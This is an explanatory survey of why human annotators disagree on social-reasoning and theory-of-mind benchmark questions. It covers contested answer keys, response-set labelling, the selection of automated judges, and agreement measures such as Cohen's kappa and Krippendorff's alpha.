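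Showing the options together gives people a hint about what the question writer had in mind. In another Social IQA question, Lee tries to remain calm when nobody answers the phone call, and readers must say what Lee needed to do before this. The official answer is "pick up the phone". A person who sees that answer alone may find it odd, because the trouble is that nobody picked up. But the other options, "send a text" and "try again", both make more sense after a failed call, so seeing all three makes it clear that the writer meant Lee's own phone. Rating each option separately removes this hint. It also adds noise, because one option may go to generous raters and another to strict ones. The raters agreed less with one another, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, than the people who chose between options.

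Counting majorities also produces higher figures than counting individuals. If each person has a 68% chance of choosing the official answer to any question, that answer will get at least three out of five votes 81% of the time. This effect could account for much of the gap between Ying and colleagues' figure and Palta and colleagues' vote. It can't explain why Sap and colleagues' workers, who also chose between written options, scored so much higher than Ying and colleagues' participants. Sliders may explain part of that difference, since they let people rate two options almost equally, and a sample of 30 questions could easily be off by several points.

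The 22.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how many keys are wrong. When people saw the whole Social IQA question, their choice matched the option with the highest separate rating only 78% of the time, so the separate ratings disagreed with other people's votes about as often as with the key. The evidence against a key is stronger when both the ratings and the vote go against it. The vote went against the key or tied on about 29% of the flagged questions. Since 22.4% of questions were flagged, that is between 6% and 7% of the total.

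The 87% figure has its own weakness, because Social IQA got its key the same way, by having people choose the best of the visible options. Repeating the procedure shows that a new group would produce much the same key, but not that its answers are the most plausible. The figure also counts a six-to-four majority among ten people as a full match. All of Palta and colleagues' annotators lived in the United States and had university degrees, so readers elsewhere might disagree with the key more often.

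### False beliefs compared with feelings, irony and motives

When people disagree with the key on a false-belief question, the disagreement can usually be traced to a line the reader missed or a fault in the story. In a BigToM story printed by Gandhi and colleagues, a teacher named Azola believes that a package on her doorstep contains a book she ordered. Wind blows the package away, and a neighbour replaces it with one containing a hand-knit scarf. The story ends with "Azola retrieves the original package with the book." The question is whether she believes the package contains the book or a scarf, and the official answer is the scarf. That makes sense if "the package" is the one now on her doorstep and she knows what the neighbour left there. A reader who takes it to mean the package she has just retrieved will say the book. A small edit to the story would remove the problem.

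Judging by a later check, faults like this are more common than the 3% that Gandhi and colleagues reported. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, noticed incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM. They had 510 people online answer a random sample of 600 questions, and kept only the 249 with more than 90% agreement. But that threshold is strict. If a dozen people answer a question, two careless replies are enough to remove it, so most of the 351 rejected questions may well have had correct answer keys.

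People with more practice seem to agree with the answer keys more often. Three postgraduate researchers who had labelled such questions before answered 249 theory-of-mind questions for Chung and colleagues. They reached a majority answer on 219, and it always matched the benchmark's. However, the sample contained only questions with an earlier answer that was correct according to the key, which probably excluded many doubtful questions and inflated the agreement.

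Disagreements about irony or feelings are harder to trace to a fault. One of the texts that Ying and colleagues used reads "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." The gold label is "ironic". Participants split between the two ends of the slider, and many were confident. Supplying a missing line would not settle the matter, because they had all read the same two sentences and interpreted them differently. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* counted the original label as one vote alongside those of four new annotators, and found that some emotions were both rare in the data and especially prone to disagreement.

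People don't consistently agree with the key more on questions about beliefs than on other questions. In Ying and colleagues' study, agreement with the key was 82% on BigToM and 53% on ToMBench's ambiguous stories. But the students who took ToMBench scored 95.0% on the ambiguous stories and only 86.8% on false beliefs. The students answered in Chinese, the language in which Chen and colleagues wrote the questions, and picked an option. Ying and colleagues' participants used sliders, and an average of only four people rated each story. The 53% figure may therefore be due as much to the format as to the stories.

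Agreement with an answer key also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. The benchmark with the highest agreement in Ying and colleagues' study is about ethics, a subject on which people are expected to disagree. One of its questions concerns a man who often argues for his political views in public. The more ethical option is to try to change his mind, and the alternatives are to beat him to death or to lock up everyone who shares his views. Almost everyone chose the first, though most rated it only between 50 and 80, apparently because they doubted that anyone should try to change his views at all. In Ash's question, by contrast, relief and pride are both natural reactions to passing a test on the second attempt, so any key would have to reject a reasonable answer.

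### What a contested key does to a leaderboard

Leaderboards rank models by their accuracy on a benchmark, so wrong answer keys limit the score a model can earn by reasoning well. If careful readers would reject 7 of every 100 gold labels, a model that always gave the careful readers' answer would score 93%. A model that scored 96% would rank higher, but it would have to match at least three of the wrong labels in every 100 to do so.

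The human average differs from this ceiling because people also make mistakes on questions whose answer key is correct. In 2023, one version of GPT-4 scored higher than the students on ToMBench's false-belief questions, so part of the students' 13% error rate must have come from their own mistakes.

Contested questions also lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. If 60% of all readers prefer one answer to a question and 40% prefer another, a majority vote of five randomly chosen readers will make the less popular answer the gold label 32% of the time. On questions like this, a model that always gave the more popular answer would score 68%, and its errors would look just like failures of social reasoning.

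Such questions can decide the ranking of models with similar scores. On the Social IQA questions that Palta and colleagues hadn't flagged, GPT-4 scored 89.9% and Yi 9B, a small open model, scored 91.0%. With the flagged questions included, the scores were 81.7% and 87.0%, so the gap grew from 1.1 points to 5.3. About five flagged questions account for nearly all of that growth. The larger Yi 34B was 3.4 points ahead of Yi 9B on the unflagged questions, but the two tied at 87.0% overall. A longer test would reduce the effect of luck on results like these, but it wouldn't fix the problem of faulty keys, because a model whose answers happened to match the key writers' preferences would keep its advantage however many questions there were.

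Removing disputed questions can leave a test that barely distinguishes between models. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on the 249 BigToM questions that passed their check, and every model scored between 93% and 100% when it answered without extra prompting techniques. Ying and colleagues argue that benchmark builders should keep the questions on which people differ, because those are the most informative about whether a model judges as people do.

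A model can also earn marks by predicting what the key writer would choose. Sap and colleagues tested this by training BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on Social IQA questions with the story and question hidden, leaving only the three options. On other questions with the same parts hidden, it picked the official answer 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It had learned something about how correct answers tend to be worded, despite the care that had gone into the wrong ones. On a question like Ash's, a model could similarly earn the mark by learning which feelings Social IQA's workers liked to write down. A model that answered "proud", the option Palta and colleagues' annotators found most plausible, would score 0.

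## Why do annotators disagree, and how can labels be collected to show it?

An annotator who rejects a benchmark's answer may have misread the story, or may have read it more carefully than the person who wrote the answer key. A benchmark builder would want to discard the misreading and keep the careful objection, but can't tell them apart when both are recorded only as the same choice of option.

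In an invented example, Omar is having dinner at a friend's house. The host offers him more stew, and he says, "No, really, I couldn't." When 100 annotators are asked whether Omar wants more stew, 70 answer no and 30 answer yes.

Some of the 30 may have been careless. Someone hurrying through a long list of stories could think the host said the line, or hit the wrong key. Others may have found the question unclear, because Omar could have an appetite for more stew and still prefer not to be served any. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes vague tasks, which rely on a poorly defined concept, from ambiguous ones, which give too little context to infer what a speaker intended. Better wording can fix the vagueness of "want", but Omar's remark would still be ambiguous because he could be full, dislike the stew, or be hungry but polite.

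Annotators also differ in culture and experience. In some families, guests customarily refuse once before accepting, so a reader from such a family may interpret a refusal as politeness while others take it literally. Annotators also disagree because most answer options don't capture degrees of belief. A reader who thinks Omar would quite like a little more has to choose yes or no, and people who share that belief can choose different answers.

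Any of these could produce the whole split.

| Source of disagreement | How it could produce 70 noes and 30 yeses | What the builder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 40 people read the story and answer no, and 60 click at random | Remove the random answers |
| Unclear question | 70 take "want" to mean "would like to be served", and 30 take it to mean "has an appetite for" | Rewrite the question |
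| Evidence that fits several states of mind | Everyone sees that he could be full or polite, and 70 think full is likelier | Keep the split |
| Culture or experience | 30 come from families where guests refuse once | Keep the split and record who gave which answer |
| Graded belief | Everyone thinks he would like a little more, and 30 count that as wanting it | Accept graded answers |

The soft label is 0.7 for no and 0.3 for yes in every row, and asking another thousand people would only measure those shares more precisely. Real data can be just as hard to interpret. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two experienced annotators found stigma in 30.0% and 24.7% of the items, while a newcomer found it in 66.7%. The newcomer may have had a lower threshold for calling something stigma, or may not have learned the definitions yet. A researcher would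 need more than the annotators' labels to find out.

### Explanations and a second look

One remedy is to ask annotators for their reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference. In this task, people read a premise and decide whether it makes a statement definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item more than one label, and wrote a sentence to explain each label they gave. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

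At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs, including their own, with no names attached. They made 7,732 judgments about whether an explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the people who gave it now reject every explanation they wrote for it. If at least one of them still accepts an explanation they wrote, the label counts as human label variation, even if few people chose it.

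In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four annotators later rejected this, including the one who wrote it. Two chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted that. The remaining explanation supported contradiction because the premise mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5. Its writer rejected it on second reading, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. Whether contradiction counts as an error here therefore depends on whether the the writer or the majority of the other annotators decides.

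The choice of who decides affects the whole dataset. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Explanations kept | Number | Different labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those the writer still accepts | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that at least two colleagues accept | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

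By the writers' own account, some of the disagreement was error, but a good deal of it was not. They withdrew about 11% of their explanations, and items still averaged one and a half labels afterwards.

Vote counts were a poor guide to which labels annotators would later withdraw. An earlier project had collected votes from 100 crowd workers on each of these items, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues used those votes to rank the 878 different labels their annotators had given. Only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors. For each of the other 65, someone who had chosen the label still defended it a month or more later. A random selection of 100 labels would have included about 15 errors. The other three annotators and GPT-4, who all had the explanations written for the labels, did better than the vote counts, identifying 47 and 46 errors per hundred.

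But some withdrawn labels may have been reasonable, since annotators read one another's explanations in the second round and may have been persuaded to drop a minority view. A stubborn annotator can also stand by a mistake. Letting colleagues decide could exclude minority views too. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed either check, 92 failed only because colleagues rejected them. On a social question, that rule could amount to a majority vote. If three annotators have never met the custom of refusing once, they may reject "he's being polite" from the only person who has.

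Each of the four annotators spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried the method only on entailment, but it should suit questions about other minds, where an annotator's reason often shows whether they made a mistake. An annotator who explained their answer about Omar's story with "The host is full" would clearly have misread it, while one who wrote "My aunt would be offended if you said yes the first time" would have understood it.

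### Asking the same person twice

An annotator who said yes about Omar by accident will probably say no next time, while one who thinks Omar is being polite will probably say yes again. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the standard check, which is to give annotators some of the same items again after a delay and compare their answers. But this takes time and money to relabel items that already have labels.

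Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement with several sources of error:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Y is the label that one annotator gives one item on one occasion, and μ is the item's true label. β is the error that comes from the item being hard or ambiguous. ρ is the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ is whatever was different on that occasion, such as tiredness or noise. An annotator who sees hurt in every curt message has a large ρ, which becomes visible once they have labelled many messages. If an annotator gives an odd answer to just one item, it could be a lapse or a considered reading of that story, and only having the same annotator label the item again can help to separate the two.

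The formula assumes that each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues also give a version for tasks with several valid interpretations, where the true label can differ between annotators. When they applied their framework to the VariErr data, they found evidence of all three kinds of error.

Asking annotators to rate the same items twice can show that they are consistent with themselves even when they disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on five-point scales for form, meaning and overall. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points. But the correlation between different annotators' ratings of meaning was only 0.445, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation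 for the disagreement. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check whether annotators were paying attention.

A changed answer is harder to interpret, because people learn from labelling. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied this learning in 25 annotators, who were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. The annotators read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and recorded the techniques used, the influencer's possible intentions and the teenager's reaction. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then 174 or 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

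The second time, the psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 1.91 intentions per dialogue, up from 1.49, and 1.83 reactions, up from 1.40. The other groups' averages hardly changed. When annotators changed how they described the consequences of giving in, 335 changes were towards calling them possible and 74 towards calling them definite. So the experts seem to have noticed more, and many annotators became more careful about what they could infer. Treating every change as noise would have meant mistaking this for unreliability. The researchers also answered questions about the task after the first 30 dialogues, which may explain part of the change.

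Annotators can also move closer together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores correlated only weakly with one another's. When two of them later rescored a subset, their new scores had a correlation of 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. Some improvement was likely because the subset included texts chosen for their very different first scores, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement. Even so, the result makes it harder to treat a person's first answer as their real opinion.

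### Asking how sure people are

Asking annotators to rate their confidence requires only one extra answer and no second round. The ratings can help distinguish firm minority views from hesitant guesses, and so help show whether a group is divided or uncertain.

The most recent evidence comes from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, November 2026), a study of entailment with text and pictures. It used 225 short captions, each with a statement to judge, and the photographs that the captions described. Five annotators judged each statement against the caption and later against the photograph, each time giving a label, an explanation and a confidence rating from 1 to 6, for a total of 2,250 annotations. The results are indirect evidence about social questions because, although the photographs often show people, annotators judged whether a statement was true of the scene,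 not what anyone in it believed or felt.

| How the five annotators split | Average confidence, caption | Average confidence, photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| 4 to 1 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| 3 to 2 | 4.67 | 4.76 |

Confidence was only slightly lower on items that divided annotators. When annotators split three to two, they still rated their confidence well above the middle of the scale, so many of them believed their interpretation rather than guessing. Ying and colleagues found similar confidence on social questions. Self-reported confidence is limited, however, because two equally confident people may give different ratings, and someone who has misread the story can still be fully confident.

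When annotators saw a photograph rather than only a caption, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The photographs resolved some ambiguities but introduced others. In the case of the dress, by contrast, clear lighting removed most of the disagreement. The photograph result suggests that adding detail to a story about Omar might not make annotators agree, because a description of his face would give them one more thing to interpret.

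Annotators also sometimes changed their reasons without changing their labels. Riedler and colleagues examined 850 pairs of explanations in which the same person had judged the same statement both ways. The person kept the label and gave a similar reason in 234 pairs, and kept the label but gave a different reason in another 157. Two annotators can likewise agree that Omar doesn't want more stew when one thinks he is full and the other thinks he dislikes it. They would probably disagree about whether to offer him dessert.

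### What different answer formats record

The answer format loses much of the information that researchers try to recover with explanations and repeats. Suppose annotator A3, who chose "annoyed" for the text "Fine, do what you want", considered "hurt" a close second. Four formats would record that opinion differently. A response set contains all the answers that an annotator considers reasonable.

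| Format | What A3 might record | What remains unknown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | annoyed | That "hurt" was a close second | One decision, so the cheapest |
| Response set | annoyed, hurt | Which is likelier | A decision about every option |
| Sliders | annoyed 80, hurt 70, indifferent 10 | Whether 70 means very hurt or very likely hurt | A rating for every option, on a scale that people use differently |
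| Stated probabilities | annoyed 50%, hurt 40%, indifferent 10% | Whether the sender could feel both | A judgment of relative likelihood, with figures that must add up to 100% |

Stated probabilities are probably the most informative format for a false-belief question, since Noor can't believe both that the pitcher contains only oat milk and that it contains only almond milk. They work less well for mixed feelings, because an annotator who is certain that the sender is both annoyed and hurt can't express that with probabilities that must add up to 100%. Sliders allow it, if the instructions specify whether a number stands for strength or likelihood. A response set avoids the numbers, but an annotator who answers "annoyed, hurt" could still mean either feeling or both.

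Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue for response sets. They expect these to be more tiring than forced choice when there are many options, but possibly easier for yes-or-no questions, because annotators don't have to break ties. They didn't measure either effect. Response sets also make analysis harder. With k options, there are 2^k − 1 possible sets, so a five-point scale has 31, too many for a handful of annotators to show how common each one is. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that most standard agreement measures assume each annotator picks one label, so they don't fit response sets.

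Letting annotators choose several answers may not be enough. The VariErr annotators could select more than one label, yet they averaged only about 1.1 choices per item, even counting "I don't know". They may have been sure of their answers, or they may have stopped at the first label that seemed right. Guerdan and colleagues avoid this doubt by asking annotators for all the options that could reasonably apply.

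### How undecided raters distort a forced choice

Forced choice is a particular problem when people and models break ties differently. Suppose human raters are asked whether "Fine, do what you want" is rude, and 40% would accept only "yes", 40% would accept either answer, and 20% would accept only "no". A language model asked the same question many times gives these three response sets in the same proportions. When only one answer is allowed, the people who would accept either choose "no", giving the sender the benefit of the doubt, while the model chooses "yes" in the cases where it would have given both answers.

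| Response set | Share of people, and of the model's replies | People's forced choice | Model's forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 40% | yes | yes |
| "Yes" and "no" | 40% | no | yes |
| Only "no" | 20% | no | no |
| **Total choosing "yes"** | | **40%** | **80%** |

The forced choices differ by 40 points although the underlying views are identical. Under majority vote, the gold label is "no" but the model usually answers "yes", so it scores 0. Response sets would have shown that 80% accept "yes" and 60% accept "no" in both cases.

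Guerdan and colleagues express the general relationship as

O = F(Eθ)

The formula reads from right to left, starting with θ, the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful thought. E then adds mistakes, such as misreading the message or overlooking an option, to give the response sets that raters would report. F describes how raters choose a single answer from their response set, and O is the resulting share of forced-choice votes for each option.

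In the example, θ is 0.4 for only "yes", 0.4 for both and 0.2 for only "no". Nobody makes mistakes, so E changes nothing. Everyone who accepts only "yes" chooses it, and nobody who accepts only "no" does. F therefore differs between people and the model only in how often an undecided rater chooses "yes", which is never for people and always for the model:

people: O(yes) = 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.4

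model: O(yes) = 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8

Mistakes would shift the result again. If a quarter of the people who accept only "yes" misread the message and report only "no", the share choosing "yes" falls from 40% to 30%, even though nobody's considered opinion has changed.

A researcher who has only the votes can't work out the raters' response sets. A result of 40% "yes" could come from the group in the table, from one in which 40% accept only "yes" and 60% accept only "no", or from one in which everybody accepts both answers and picks "yes" 40% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, researchers can recover the response sets from the votes only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each possible response set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough, provided raters are told to use it whenever both answers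 are reasonable.

The same ambiguity can make a model's judgments seem closer to people's than they are. Suppose a model accepts only "yes" in 40% of its replies and only "no" in the other 60%. Its forced choices would perfectly match those of the people in the table, even though 40% of those people think either answer is reasonable and the model never accepts both.

### Choosing an automated judge

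These distortions matter because developers now use language models to grade other models' answers (LLM-as-a-judge). They usually choose a judge by checking how often its ratings match a human gold label. Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this method picks the best judge, using 9 commercial models and 11 rating tasks. With response sets as the standard, they measured how well each selected judge filtered out unwanted answers and estimated how common such answers were. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by agreement on response sets.

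That figure is the worst case, and it depends on an assumption about which answers people would accept. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They let β be the probability that someone who chose the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They then varied β over the range they had estimated for the models, whose response sets they could collect directly. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, those estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

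The harm from forced choice depends on β. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, comparing the full distribution of forced-choice votes worked almost as well as using response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Choosing a model by its agreement with a single gold label gave worse results even when β was low. Nobody knows the value of β for human raters on these tasks, so the experiment shows that the usual method can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. It also assumes that all raters break ties in the same way, whereas a cautious person and a blunt one might resolve the same doubt in opposite directions.

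Only one of the 11 tasks, rating the toxicity of online comments, was clearly social. The instructions defined toxicity partly by how likely a comment was to make the reader leave the discussion. Guerdan and colleagues chose comments on which the original raters had disagreed, so doubtful cases were probably more common than in an ordinary collection. Three other tasks were about inference. One of these, judging which event best explained how a short story got from its beginning to its end, sometimes involves people's motives. Five tasks concerned the quality or accuracy of summaries, and two concerned whether a reply in a conversation was understandable and whether it used a given fact. None was directly about what someone believed, felt or intended.

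The 31% therefore shouldn't be applied to judges of social reasoning, but the underlying problem probably affects them too. For example, a model might be asked why the friend wrote "Fine, do what you want", and answer, "She's hurt but doesn't want an argument." A grader must mark this as acceptable or unacceptable. Many people would find the explanation plausible but unproven, and could defend either mark. If human graders fail such answers and the automated judge passes them, the judge will inflate the scores of models that speculate about feelings. A developer who noticed the gap might conclude that the judge is bad at social reasoning, when it is only more lenient in doubtful cases.

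Clearer instructions can remove some of this trouble. A developer could tell graders to pass any explanation that a reasonable reader might give, or to pass only those that the text supports better than the alternatives. Either rule would make people and judges resolve doubts in the same way, but the two rules would favor different models, so the developer has to decide what the test is for. Where no rule seems right, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets for at least a small sample of items that also have forced-choice ratings, and using that sample to estimate how raters choose when more than one answer seems reasonable to them. This worked well in their simulations, which assumed that raters make this choice in the same way for every item. Their method also requires a fixed list of marks, so it doesn't cover judges that score answers from 1 to 100.

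Automated judges can also be inconsistent, which Guerdan and colleagues' simulations of rater error left out. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had models repeatedly grade the same material, including summaries and chatbot conversations, and found that the scores varied considerably from run to run, in the worst cases almost arbitrarily. A single verdict on a doubtful social answer may therefore not reflect how the judge would usually score it, and a developer would have to repeat the question to find out.

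## What do agreement measures reveal, and how many annotators are needed?

Explanations, repeat labels and response sets all cost extra, so most benchmark builders collect a few forced choices per item and publish one figure for how much their annotators agreed. Even a high figure doesn't mean there were enough annotators to measure a distribution of answers.

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer. Of the ten annotators who read "Fine, do what you want", six chose annoyed, three hurt and one indifferent. Each of the six agrees with five others, each of the three agrees with two others, and the last agrees with nobody:

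agreement = (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) ÷ (10 × 9) = 36 ÷ 90 = 0.40

Two annotators picked at random would therefore give the same label 40% of the time, even though 60% chose the majority answer.

Some agreement would occur even if nobody read the message. Two people who pick at random between two labels agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

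Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, pₑ, is how often the two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa below 0 means they agreed less often than expected by chance.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for larger groups, provided every item has the same number of labels. The observed agreement is now the average over all items, and the expected agreement comes from everyone's labels pooled together. Suppose the ten annotators also label "No worries, either is fine", and nine choose indifferent and one hurt. Pairwise agreement on that message is 0.80, so the average for the two messages is 0.60. Of the 20 labels, 30% are annoyed, 20% hurt and 50% indifferent:

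pₑ = 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.38

κ = (0.60 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.35

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels among the items. For the two messages, Dₒ is 0.40, Dₑ is about 0.65 and alpha is 0.39. Alpha is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because it corrects for the small number of labels. With thousands of labels, the two would be almost identical.

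Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. The annotators who rated the sarcasm of the reply "hi" gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. For numerical ratings, alpha usually squares the differences, so a difference between 1 and 3 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2. The basic forms of both kappas would count each as a complete disagreement.

| Measure | When it applies | Main drawback |
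|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any number of annotators choosing between categories | Ignores agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who label the same items | Can't handle larger groups |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of labels for every item, not necessarily from the same people | Can't handle missing labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, missing labels, categories or ratings | Depends on how the researcher weighs different disagreements |

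### When one label is rare

If two annotators label 100 replies as sarcastic or not and agree on 90, their kappa could indicate excellent agreement or agreement worse than chance, depending on how many replies each of them labels sarcastic.

| | Both say sarcastic | Both say not sarcastic | Only one says sarcastic | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm is rare | 0 | 90 | 10 (5 each) | 0.905 | −0.05 |
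| Labels are balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 (5 each) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the first row, each annotator labeled five replies sarcastic, but they never picked the same one. Their labels are useless for testing whether a model can detect sarcasm, and the low kappa correctly reflects that. But the low kappa doesn't show that the annotators were careless, since they may have found the other 90 replies easy. A benchmark builder can show which label the annotators disagree on by reporting agreement for each one. When one annotator said "not sarcastic", the other agreed 95% of the time in the first row and 90% in the second. For "sarcastic", the figures are 0% and 90%.

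Kappa can also change with how common a label is, even if the annotators are equally accurate. Suppose two people each have a 90% chance of correctly judging whether any given reply is sarcastic, and they make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of replies in any collection. If half the replies are sarcastic, their kappa will be 0.64, but if only 5% are, it will be 0.25. A low kappa on ordinary conversation, where sarcasm is uncommon, therefore does not prove that the annotators were worse than those who labelled a balanced collection.

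### What a single coefficient hides

An agreement coefficient averages over items, so very different datasets can have the same coefficient. Suppose ten annotators answer 100 yes-or-no questions about what characters intend, and "yes" and "no" are equally common overall.

| | Votes | Average pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 9 to 1 on all 100 questions | 0.80 | 0.60 |
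| Dataset B | 10 to 0 on 64 questions, 5 to 5 on 36 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Datasets A and B have the same kappa, but a majority vote settles every question in A, while more than a third of B's answer key would depend on how the builder broke ties. Anyone who had the votes for each question would see this difference.

The coefficient also doesn't show why people disagreed. The lone dissenter in dataset A could be a different careless person each time, or one person who consistently reads refusals as politeness. In the VariErr study, mistakes accounted for only part of the disagreement. Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues developed disagreement deconvolution, a method that estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves and uses this to separate stable opinions from noise.

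Agreement also depends on the task. For the same Social IQA questions, Palta and colleagues found an alpha of 0.46 when people rated each option separately and 0.66 when they chose the best one. The separate ratings still helped identify contested questions, because votes for the best answer tended to be more divided when the two most plausible options had similar ratings.

### Dropping the questions that divide people

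Deleting the 36 tied questions from dataset B would raise kappa from 0.60 to 1 without changing any answers, because everybody agreed on the remaining questions. A model that was always certain could then get a perfect score, and the test would not show whether it recognises ambiguous situations.

With few annotators, this kind of filter also depends on luck. If people are evenly divided on a question, three randomly chosen annotators will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the question will pass as clear. With five annotators, this will happen 6% of the time. If 90% of people agree on a question, five annotators will be unanimous only 59% of the time, so requiring unanimity would discard about two in five such questions.

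Some questions should be deleted, such as the one that offers "anxious" as something Skylar needed to do before checking the stove. It should be deleted because that option is faulty, whereas low agreement is only a sign that a question may be faulty. Palta and colleagues encourage builders to offer annotators a choice such as "question does not make sense", which would help separate broken questions from ones like Omar's, where the story makes sense but supports more than one reading.

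### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

Researchers have often claimed that a model can't agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with one another. If that were true, a model that reached the human level of agreement would have nothing more to learn from the dataset.

The question about Omar and the stew is a simple counterexample. Since 70% of readers answer "no", two random readers agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always answers "no" agrees with a random reader 70% of the time. Its agreement is higher than a person's because it never gives the less popular answer.

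*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested the claim with simulations. Two artificial annotators sorted items into two classes, with some randomness in their choices. Each labelled half of the 1,000 items used to train a simple statistical model, and both labelled another 100 items for testing. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35.

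In a second experiment, annotators could differ in their thresholds for using a label, choose more consistently, and use a clue the model never saw. The model came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations. In one fairly realistic combination, the annotators differed slightly, with a kappa of 0.61, and the model lacked a minor clue. The model did worst when it lacked an important clue and the annotators shared a threshold. A language model that doesn't know the custom of refusing once could be in that position, so it may still be unable to reach the level of human agreement.

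An earlier search of published work, which Richie and colleagues cite, had found 20 real systems that beat the agreement between annotators, on tasks that included detecting deception. Believing that this agreement sets a ceiling on model scores can waste money. When SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, was created in 2015, its developers collected new human ratings partly because they thought models had reached the ceiling on older tests, but those tests might still have been useful. The belief probably survives because it is partly true. In the first simulation, the model tended to score higher when the annotators agreed more.

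A model can beat people on a contested question just by always giving the popular answer, so a higher score isn't evidence of superhuman insight. Suppose each reader has a 70% chance of answering "no" to Omar's question, and the gold label is the majority vote of five readers. A model that always says "no" will match the label 84% of the time, while another reader will match it only 63% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes agreement between annotators, which researchers can observe, from accuracy against the true answer, which they can't. If annotators all mistake a customer's polite "thank you" for gratitude, for example, their agreement will be high even though their accuracy is low.

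### Split-half reliability

The distribution of answers can be very stable even when individuals disagree. Researchers check this with split-half reliability. They randomly split each item's annotators into two halves, calculate each half's average rating or share of votes, and correlate the two sets of results across items. They usually repeat this with many random splits and average the correlations.

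Each half has only half as many people as the full sample, so the correlation r understates how reliable the full sample is. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability of the full sample = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

If 20 people rate a set of messages and the average ratings from two halves of ten correlate at 0.80, the averages from all 20 can be expected to correlate at about 0.89 (1.6 ÷ 1.8) with those from another 20 people like them.

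A more general version, kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), gives the reliability of a sample k times as large. Suppose that two individual annotators' ratings correlate at just 0.2, which would look dismal in most published tables. The averages of 50 such people would have a reliability of

50 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 0.93

So even when agreement is low, a study can measure precisely what people think on average. The formula assumes that additional annotators resemble the existing ones.

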